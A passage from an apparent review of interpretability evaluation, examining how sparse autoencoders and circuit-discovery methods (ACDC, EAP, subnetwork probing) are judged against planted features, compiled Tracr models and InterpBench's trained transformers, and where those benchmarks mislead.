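| Bussmann's version | Only to choose the design | 0.989 | not given |
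| Logistic regression probes | Yes | 0.974 | – |
| Decoder trained on the true strengths | Yes | – | 0.87 |
| Oracle | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The best original SAE scored 0.22 below a perfect MCC, and 0.13 of that gap remains even with a perfect encoder. More than half of the gap therefore comes from minimising squared error with too few latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, so a good SAE should still find clean directions. This probably describes the problem researchers face, although nobody has counted the features of a language model. It does not support the more specific claim that SAEs struggle with "superposition, correlation, and hierarchy". All the SAEs in the paper have the same width, so the tests cannot separate those difficulties from the shortage of latents.

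In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and no tree structure among them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. When all features fired equally often, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every activation, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number over a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200, and two other types did about as badly. When firing rates varied widely, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. The TopK result shows that the features could be recovered from the equal-rate data, so the other three types failed on a solvable problem, and not because they had too few latents.

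*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds theoretical support. It analyses SAEs on data that obey the hypothesis and concludes that they do not recover the planted features in general. The more a feature overlaps with others, the more its recovered strength shrinks, and in severe cases it vanishes.

There is good evidence, then, that common SAEs fail even when the hypothesis is true, but this doesn't establish that the same weakness limits them on language models. If it does, fixing it should help there, and so far nobody has shown that it does. Chanin reports that the refining encoder seems to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark. At gentler settings, the effect was too small to distinguish from noise in the existing metrics. Chanin suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model. *Inference and learning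 in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites similar results from other researchers, in which extra refinement steps improved the reconstruction of real activations but barely changed how well the latents worked as probes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen there. For example, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but do poorly at probing, both on the benchmark and on Gemma-2-2B. This is some evidence for their argument, since a badly unrealistic generator would probably have missed some of the five. But all five were published before the benchmark, and it is easier to build a generator that agrees with known results than one that predicts new ones. The refining encoder was a new prediction, and it has not yet been confirmed in language models.

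### Whether the trees favour Matryoshka SAEs

The design of Matryoshka SAEs suits features arranged in trees. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the "animal" direction into its "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent off whenever there is a dog. The "animal" latent then has unexplained gaps, a fault known as absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest group of latents has no room for a "dog" latent, so its "animal" latent has to fire for dogs too. In a comment on *SAEBench*, the benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, Chanin doubted that this reasoning fully works, because it assumes that a narrow SAE reconstructs parent features perfectly. The tilted latent in the example above shows how that assumption can fail. Even so, Matryoshka SAEs should do well on synthetic data with many feature trees.

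The settings of SynthSAEBench closely fit the Matryoshka autoencoder. The 128 trees together have 128 features at the top level, 512 at the second, 2,048 at the third and 8,192 at the bottom. The Matryoshka groups end at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The generator assigns firing rates level by level, so the 128 most common features are the ones at the tops of the trees, and the smallest group has one latent for each.

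About a third of the planted features belong to no tree, but they probably do little to balance the test, because they are the rarest features and SAEs tend to learn the most common ones first. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, and Chanin's audit takes these to be roughly the ones an SAE of this width learns.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ablations, which vary one setting at a time, do not show whether the trees are the reason Matryoshka SAEs lead on recovery. The ablations change the strength and complexity of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of the strengths and the shape of the trees, but never remove the trees. The version with differently shaped trees still has 128 of them, each with two children per parent and six generations below the top, and together they contain 16,256 of the 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs lead on recovery in that version too, as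 one would expect whether or not the trees are the reason.

Korznikov and colleagues' data have no trees, and on those data Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs and far worse than TopK SAEs. This suggests that the trees matter, though their generator differs from SynthSAEBench in several other ways. Training details may also explain part of the difference between the two results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a specially designed loss to their Matryoshka SAEs to revive latents that had stopped firing, and this raised the SAEs' scores.

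Results on real models are evidence that the lead does not come only from the generator. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs substantially outperformed other types at separating concepts in language models, and that the advantage grew with the size of the SAE. The metrics used for such comparisons have their own problems, but the result is at least consistent with real concepts forming hierarchies. The trees in SynthSAEBench may therefore favor the better method and still exaggerate its lead. A run with the trees switched off and the firing rates unchanged would show by how much. The software supports such a run, and training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

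The ranking also changes with how much a feature's firing strength varies. In the standard benchmark, a feature fires with nearly the same strength every time. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso widened the spread of strengths from 0.5 to as much as 10, F1 fell for every SAE type, and the plain L1 SAE, the oldest of the five designs, had the best MCC. They do not know what caused these changes.

F1 is also harder to interpret at the widest setting. With a mean of 4.5 and a spread of 10, about a third of the strengths are negative and get set to zero. The paper's definition of F1 still counts those features as firing, so even a perfect method would miss them. MCC does not have this problem. The change in which SAE scores best on MCC matters because nobody knows how widely the strengths vary in a real model. Researchers who had started from a wide spread would have published a benchmark in which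 the simplest SAE recovers directions best.

### Features that are not directions

All of these generators plant straight directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list this as a limitation of the benchmark, and evidence suggests that language models also use other shapes. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, sentences that differed only in the day of the week, and found that the activations lay around a circle. Activations for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a curved surface. When the researchers moved an activation along such a curve, from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly to match.

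A circle occupies two dimensions and has no single direction for a latent to match, so MCC cannot score it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to extend their generator to curved features but note that evaluating SAEs on such data is difficult.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. A few latents could roughly reconstruct the circle, but the training loss kept falling as dozens more divided it into shorter arcs, each with its own latent. In a large SAE, one common curved feature might use up latents that could have gone to rarer features.

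Their model of this competition is simple. Let the k-th commonest ordinary feature occur at a rate proportional to k^−(1+α), and let n latents on the circle leave a loss proportional to n^−β. The best allocation adds latents to the circle until one more would reduce the loss no further than spending it on the next undiscovered feature. Leaving out constants, that happens when

n^−(1+β) = k^−(1+α)

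so n grows as k^((1+α)/(1+β)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is above 1, and the circle takes an ever larger share of the latents as the SAE grows. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

This depends on whether the points in the planted shape also vary in their distance from the centre. When that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, extra latents soon stopped helping and the SAEs did not divide the shape up. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know which case is closer to real models.

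Bhalla and colleagues tested a wider range of shapes. They planted 48, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each sample by adding together points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. Their recovery score measures how well a small group of latents reconstructs a shape by itself. The right group size is the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere.

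The score was highest within a narrow range of sparsity. With too few active latents, unrelated groups of latents each covered fragments of a shape. A large number of redundant latents fired for every point when too many were active. The 48 shapes together occupy about as many dimensions as the space has, so this generator is far less crowded than SynthSAEBench, but the shapes were still split into fragments.

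SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B behaved like the synthetic-data SAEs with too many active latents. Across five types of SAE, the reconstruction of a curve kept improving well after the group of latents outnumbered the curve's dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. No one planted these curves, so the comparison relies on the researchers' own reconstruction of them, but here a result on synthetic data did carry over to a natural model.

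Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many disappointing SAE results come from a mismatch between straight directions and curved features, not from a failure of the SAEs. That is close to the explanation Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set out to reject. Both groups can be partly right, since SAEs miss planted features even when those features are straight directions, and some real features are curved. Measuring how much each problem contributes would require a generator that mixes straight and curved features in known proportions, at a realistic level of crowding, and a score that is fair to both kinds of feature.

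## Planted features as a check on interpretability scores

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers who compare SAEs on real activations rely on indirect scores. Many of these scores come from SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. Four of them matter first:

- **Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.
- **Automated interpretability** uses two language models. One describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and the other uses the description to predict which further texts activate it.
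- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept, such as a positive review, from one latent or a handful.
- **Causal editing** replaces the latents for "Paris", say, with those for "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

Researchers can check an interpretability score by applying it to SAEs that ought to do badly, or to SAEs trained on planted features, where they can measure the SAE's quality directly.

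### What counts as recovering a feature

When firing rates varied in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, though three of them recovered less than a tenth of the planted features. The uneven firing rates account for much of the gap between the two scores. The rates ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.063, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 per cent of features produced about 55 per cent of all firings. The SAEs found almost no other features. But when all features fired equally often, the three weaker types still explained about 67 per cent of the variance while recovering almost none of the features.

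Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A random dictionary of the same size would typically reach only about 0.35, so chance does not inflate the count. Other studies report higher figures partly because they use different measures. MCC, the score in SynthSAEBench, averages the similarities instead of counting those above a threshold. An SAE whose latents all had a similarity of 0.78 to their features would have an MCC of 0.78 but would have recovered no features by the 0.8 rule. MCC also ignores features for which a narrow SAE has no latent, which is why the oracle could score 1 with only a quarter of the planted directions.

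The definitions probably don't explain every disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and averaged the similarity between planted features and their closest latents. With 20 active latents, TopK scored highest at 0.64 and Matryoshka lowest at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs ahead of both BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the same benchmark. A different definition might reorder SAEs with similar scores but is unlikely to move the leader to last place, so differences in training are a more likely cause.

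### Baselines with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared these with three baselines, each of which keeps part of the SAE random.

1. The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it. Training adjusts only the encoder.
2. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets them move a little. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
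3. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which activations a latent responds to. Training adjusts only the latent's firing threshold and its decoder direction.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
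| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues put it too strongly when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They report baseline scores of 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on both tasks. Across two language models and all versions of the baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results do support the paper's narrower claim that a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

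The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training could have turned each latent a long way towards a real feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space rarely exceed 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that a given feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any random starting direction, but that rules out only close alignment. Their test with a tighter limit of 0.95 is better evidence. A latent can then reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to its starting point, yet the baseline still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

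Random decoder directions are a weak test of interpretability and probing scores, because both scores depend only on when a latent fires. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent received another latent's direction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.79 and probing with five latents at 0.86. A random decoder can affect these scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns. The frozen encoder tests them more directly, and interpretability did fall there, with only about 30 per cent of latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

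Causal editing depends on the decoder, and Chanin's shuffling cut the editing score from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen baselines probably scored higher because training fitted the rest of the SAE to the random part, whereas shuffling breaks that fit. If so, a latent can score well on editing when its direction fits its firing pattern, even if neither corresponds to a true feature.

The editing scores also need a floor for comparison, because an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, only about 0.04 below the trained SAE's 0.527.

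The same doubts apply to the paper's inference about TopK SAEs. These did almost perfectly on the equal-rate data, but on Gemma their frozen versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic data. But if we cannot tell from these scores whether an SAE has found the true features, the scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

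### An audit with an oracle

Chanin, who helped build both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, used SynthSAEBench to audit SAEBench's scores. The audit covers 35 SAEs, with five types at seven levels of sparsity each. Chanin added the oracle, which should rank first, and three damaged SAEs, which should rank near the bottom. Two of the damaged SAEs had random weights and one had a shuffled decoder.

Planted features have no meaning in words, so the tasks are about the features themselves, such as whether feature 1,347 is firing. This excludes automated interpretability and causal editing, which need real text or a real language model. Some tasks use the rarer features, which Chanin assumes SAEs of this width do not learn. These tasks are negative controls, since a sound score on them should not rise with the SAE's quality.

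Besides sparse probing, the audit tests two scores that involve switching latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier to detect one feature, using examples in which a second feature always appears with it. It then switches off the latents most associated with the second feature and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four sibling features, switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than that of the other three.

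The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means that the score and MCC rank the SAEs in the same order.

| Score, with the numbers of latents used | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, features out of reach | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
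| TPP, features out of reach | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP and SCR usually use ten latents. At that setting, TPP has almost no relation to SAE quality, and it tracks quality better on features the SAE is not supposed to represent. SCR correlates with quality with ten latents, but it ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores.

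Both failures may occur because SCR switches off a set number of latents, however few represent the feature. The oracle represents the second feature with one latent, or with two when the task combines two features. Switching off ten latents therefore removes eight or nine that should have stayed on, and switching off 500 removes an eighth of the dictionary. SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of latents and would lose a much smaller share, so the −0.64 may exaggerate how badly SCR does on them.

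Sparse probing did reasonably well, and better still on tasks that combined several features, reaching +0.87 with 16 latents. Its main weakness was that scores hit a ceiling on single features, where almost every trained SAE was more than 99 per cent accurate with 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These results are compatible with the high probing scores of the random baselines, because a score can rank trained SAEs roughly correctly and still be high for a random one. When Chanin replaced the weights of the Gemma SAE with random ones and kept the same number of latents active, the probing score with five latents fell only from 0.86 to 0.74.

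SCR and TPP passed this check on the real SAE. Both scores fell to about zero with random weights and with the shuffled decoder, which probing had not detected.

### How far the verdicts depend on the generator

The audit tests the scores on data built on the same hypothesis as the SAEs. It defines quality as closeness to planted directions, and every concept in its tasks is one feature or a simple combination of features. In a language model, a concept such as "written in French" may not correspond to any small set of directions. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can predict a concept, so the data favor both this score and the SAEs. Sparse probing's good result is therefore weaker evidence than the poor results of SCR and TPP, because the data had the structure that those two scores are meant to detect.

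Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the generator. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when firing strengths varied more, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired one and a half times as often. Chanin counts this instability against SCR and argues that noise in the choice of tasks cannot explain it. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one draw of tasks. With five SAEs, moving one from first place to last lowers a perfect correlation to 0.

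Sparse probing was just as unstable, with correlations of +0.90, 0.00 and +1.00 on the same three variants. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between MCC and sparsity on that variant rather than to a fault in the score. That may be right, but a similar irregularity could also explain the −0.10 for SCR, and five SAEs are too few to tell.

The negative control for probing also depended on the generator. When Chanin included the oracle and the damaged SAEs, the correlation for single features out of reach was +0.23 on the standard data, +0.67 with more variable strengths, and +0.73 with more frequent firing. Chanin's explanation is that a classifier can detect these features through other latents that tend to fire with them. A high score on them is therefore not clearly a mistake, so they are a poor negative control on those variants.

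### Evidence that needs no planted features

Evidence against SCR and TPP also comes from a real language model. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP with 50 or more latents declined on all four. SCR at its usual setting declined on two, by about 0.09 and 0.05 between the first 100 million tokens and the end of training. Chanin estimates that a difference of about 0.03 is enough to distinguish two single measurements of SCR at this setting.

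A falling score is a fault in the metric only if training really improves the SAE. Better reconstruction alone is not enough to show this, as the Matching Pursuit SAEs demonstrated, but here probing, automated interpretability and causal editing improved too. The editing result is the most useful evidence because editing depends on the decoder, as SCR and TPP do.

TPP scores are also noisy. When the same SAE was scored five times with different random seeds, TPP with ten latents averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so a small gap between two SAEs could easily be noise. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. Both were meant to measure how well SAEs separate concepts, so their failure weakens the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs do this better on real language models.

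The better scores also have limits. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven reliably detected any difference between the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use.

A language model with random weights can serve as a negative control too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights had been set at random. In many settings, these SAEs had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to SAEs for the trained models. A random model still carries information about the words it receives, so a latent that responds to one word may be easy to describe. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned.

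Another approach is to build a reference answer from a natural model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on the two names and their order. To get a direction for each value, such as "Mary" as the recipient, the researchers averaged the activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Adding the relevant directions to the overall average approximated the original activation.

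Makelov and colleagues then put these approximations back into GPT-2 Small to see whether it still completed the sentences correctly, and edited one name at a time to see whether its answer changed as expected. SAEs can be tested in the same way, with the supervised directions as the standard. Some newer types, including TopK, were competitive with that standard when trained on sentences from the task. The method is laborious because someone has to work out the relevant attributes for every task, and choosing them poorly makes the standard unreliable. It also assumes that activations are sums of directions, but a failure of that assumption can be detected here because GPT-2 Small would stop completing the sentences correctly.

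## Transformers compiled or trained to contain a known circuit

Even if we know which features a network represents, we still need to learn how it computes them. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component alternately read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Every component can read what earlier ones wrote, so researchers represent the model as a graph with components as nodes and possible connections as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that carries out a particular task.

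Several methods search for circuits automatically:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, cutting one edge at a time and restoring it only if the cut changes the output noticeably.
- **Subnetwork probing** learns which components or edges to switch off, with a penalty for each one left on.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to the signals inside the model.
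- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the slopes at several points between the original signal and its replacement.

The usual check is faithfulness, which means disabling everything outside the circuit and seeing whether the model still does the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies leave all of a chosen component's outgoing connections active, including ones the method never selected, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

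Researchers have also scored methods against circuits found by hand, such as the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt that this circuit is a reliable answer key. When they replaced each component's activation with its activation on a different sentence, the average effect was 0.028 for components in the circuit and 0.009 for those outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside. The MLP in the first layer had an effect of 0.999, yet the answer key used to test ACDC does not include it.

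### Compiling a program into weights

A compiled transformer, like the handcrafted models used to test feature attribution, has a mechanism that its makers wrote. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

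Their main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first line marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

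1. It traces the program to get a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited.
3. It translates each operation into a component. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP, and selecting and averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
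5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and stacks the components.
6. It writes out the weights.

The attention head can compute an average because it always takes a weighted average of its inputs. Tracr gives the selected tokens attention scores so much higher than the others that they share nearly all the weight equally. At the third position, each of the three tokens gets a weight of 1/3.

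The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. An MLP computes the marks and a later attention head averages them. The model also contains an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because Tracr always alternates the two layer types, starting with attention.

In a compiled model, unlike a natural one, most weights and activations are zero, features never overlap, and components outside the circuit are idle. It also lacks the normalisation layers that rescale the residual stream in ordinary transformers. It is a good test of whether a circuit-discovery program works at all, but a poor test of a sparse autoencoder, because its features are already separate. A baseline that listed the components with nonzero weights could score well without analysing any computation. Lindner and colleagues warn that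 tools may exploit the tidy layout, and recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar. They add that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack.

Other ways of writing weights from a program can give equally tidy results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models directly wrote the weights of small game-playing networks. One had 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486 and used 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

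Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled model stores each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as the size of a single value. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the compressed model did.

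### Training a transformer to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers for their benchmark, InterpBench. Of its 86 models, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. Each model has up to four attention heads per layer, so some heads can stay outside the circuit. Before training, the researchers assigned each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one.

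The training uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but give one of its components the activation it would have on another input. Suppose the fraction model reads x, a, c, x, and we replace the output of its first MLP with the output for a, a, c, x. The marks change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1, so the model should return 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

Interchange intervention training (IIT), an earlier technique, makes the same swap in the compiled model and the new one, and penalises any difference between their outputs. It also penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped. But it never swaps components that have no counterpart in the program.

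Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that component A computes 3x + 2, B computes x, C computes −x, and the network adds them up. For an input of 1, the output is 5, which is correct. If we give A its value for an input of 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is what the program would return after the same swap. The network therefore has no IIT loss. But if we give B its value for an input of 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. B therefore affects the output, but the answer key lists only A, so a method that correctly reported B would lose points.

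The strict version, SIIT, adds a third loss, which penalises the network if swapping a component outside the planned circuit makes the output incorrect. In the example, it would penalise the 8. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the models behaved as required in every swap on the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. In a further test, swapping an outside component usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9 per cent of them. In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any circuit component changed every output. Models trained without the third loss often had outside components with large effects.

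### Where the planted circuit is less clean

A network can satisfy all three losses and still depend on a component outside the circuit. Suppose A computes only 3x, B does nothing, and C always outputs 2. The network correctly outputs 3x + 2, swapping A has the right effect, and swapping C changes nothing because C has the same value for every input. But if we set C to zero, the output falls to 3x. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that outside components can contribute constants in this way.

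Gupta and colleagues tested the 16 models with zero ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero, and found effects outside the circuit in half of them. In the model that computes the running fraction of "x", zeroing one outside component changed 43 per cent of the outputs. In a model that tracks opening and closing brackets, zeroing one changed all of them. In a spam detector, zeroing circuit components had no effect, while zeroing an outside component changed 10 per cent of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. Whether a component that supplies only a constant belongs to a circuit is partly a matter of definition. A method that tests components by zeroing them will include it, and the benchmark will count that as an error.

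Mean ablation also raises doubts. Replacing the activation of a single component outside the circuit with its average has almost no effect in any of the 16 models. But when Gupta and colleagues did this to all the components outside the circuit at once, median accuracy across the models was about 86 per cent, and the running-fraction model scored 0. That model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the original output. Only 84 per cent of its answers were within even 0.25.

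Gupta and colleagues suggest that disabling many components at once can push the activations outside their normal range, as also happens in natural models. Another possible reason is that the strictness loss swapped only one outside component at a time, so nothing in the training prevented several small effects from adding up. Gupta and colleagues swapped a random selection of outside components together for the 69 models they added later.

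An inaccurate planted circuit can also affect benchmarks that reuse it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives AI agents the planted circuits from InterpBench and asks them to explain what each component does. The reference answers come from the original programs, so they will be incomplete wherever a component outside the planted circuit contributes to the output.

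### How realistic the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT and Tracr models with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same small tasks. For the running-fraction task, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and the ordinary model's, which is zero if the two are identical, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. They also ran ACDC at different thresholds, disabled the components it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the average correlation with the ordinary models' accuracies was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the Tracr models.

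These results show that SIIT removes the most obvious oddities of compiled models. They are weaker evidence of how the computation is organised, since shuffling the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged. The ordinary models in the comparison are also tiny and do one task each. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that SIIT models inherit Tracr's lack of normalisation layers.

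The strictness loss may also leave a planting by-product. Gupta and colleagues say that it makes components outside the circuit constant across the inputs used for the task. If so, a method could find much of the circuit by checking which activations vary, without testing what causes the output. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that methods can do well without interventions. It fits a sparse regression to a model's activations. Across 16 InterpBench models, the regression made as many errors as EAP-IG on 11 and differed by at most one edge on the other five. The regression may be using the by-product, or it may simply be a good method. A baseline that ranked components by the variance of their activations would help to tell which, just as sorting by variance did for causal graphs.

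A method trained on planted circuits could learn such clues without anyone noticing. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. They kept related programs and matching circuits out of the test set, but all the models came from the same training procedure, and they limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

### Small gradients and the ranking of methods

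Gupta and colleagues scored the methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit. Guessing scores 0.5. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time (effect size ≈ 0.74). The two methods had performed about equally in earlier tests on a few circuits, most of them found by hand.

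ACDC was not statistically distinguishable from EAP-IG (p ≈ 0.10, effect size 0.56). It beat subnetwork probing on edges at the usual significance level (p ≈ 0.03), but the effect size was only 0.54, smaller than against EAP-IG. The claim that ACDC is substantially better therefore holds against the component version of subnetwork probing but not the edge version. Plain EAP did worst, with an effect size of 0.91 in ACDC's favor.

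Gupta and colleagues found that the trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap. This could put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, since both rely on gradients.

For example, suppose a component supplies the evidence for a yes-or-no answer, and the model turns evidence u into a probability of "yes" equal to 1/(1 + e^−u). The evidence is 10 on the original input and −10 on the replacement, so swapping it takes the probability from 0.99995 to 0.00005. EAP multiplies the change in evidence, −20, by the slope at the starting point, 0.000045, and estimates a change of only −0.0009. Averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the two values gives an estimate of −0.998, close to the true change of −0.9999. EAP-IG averages slopes in this way, which may be why it did well on the same models.

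Small gradients do not always hurt EAP, because AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. EAP scores worse when the gradients nearly vanish for important edges but not for unimportant ones. To find out whether the benchmark is unfair to EAP, researchers would need to check whether the same thing happens in natural models.

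A second set of results suggests that small gradients are only part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues reran the methods on their 16 test models, 15 of which came from InterpBench. The precision and recall in the table are for circuits with no more edges than the planted one. Precision is the share of reported edges that are in the planted circuit, and recall is the share of planted edges that the method reported. All figures are medians.

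| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

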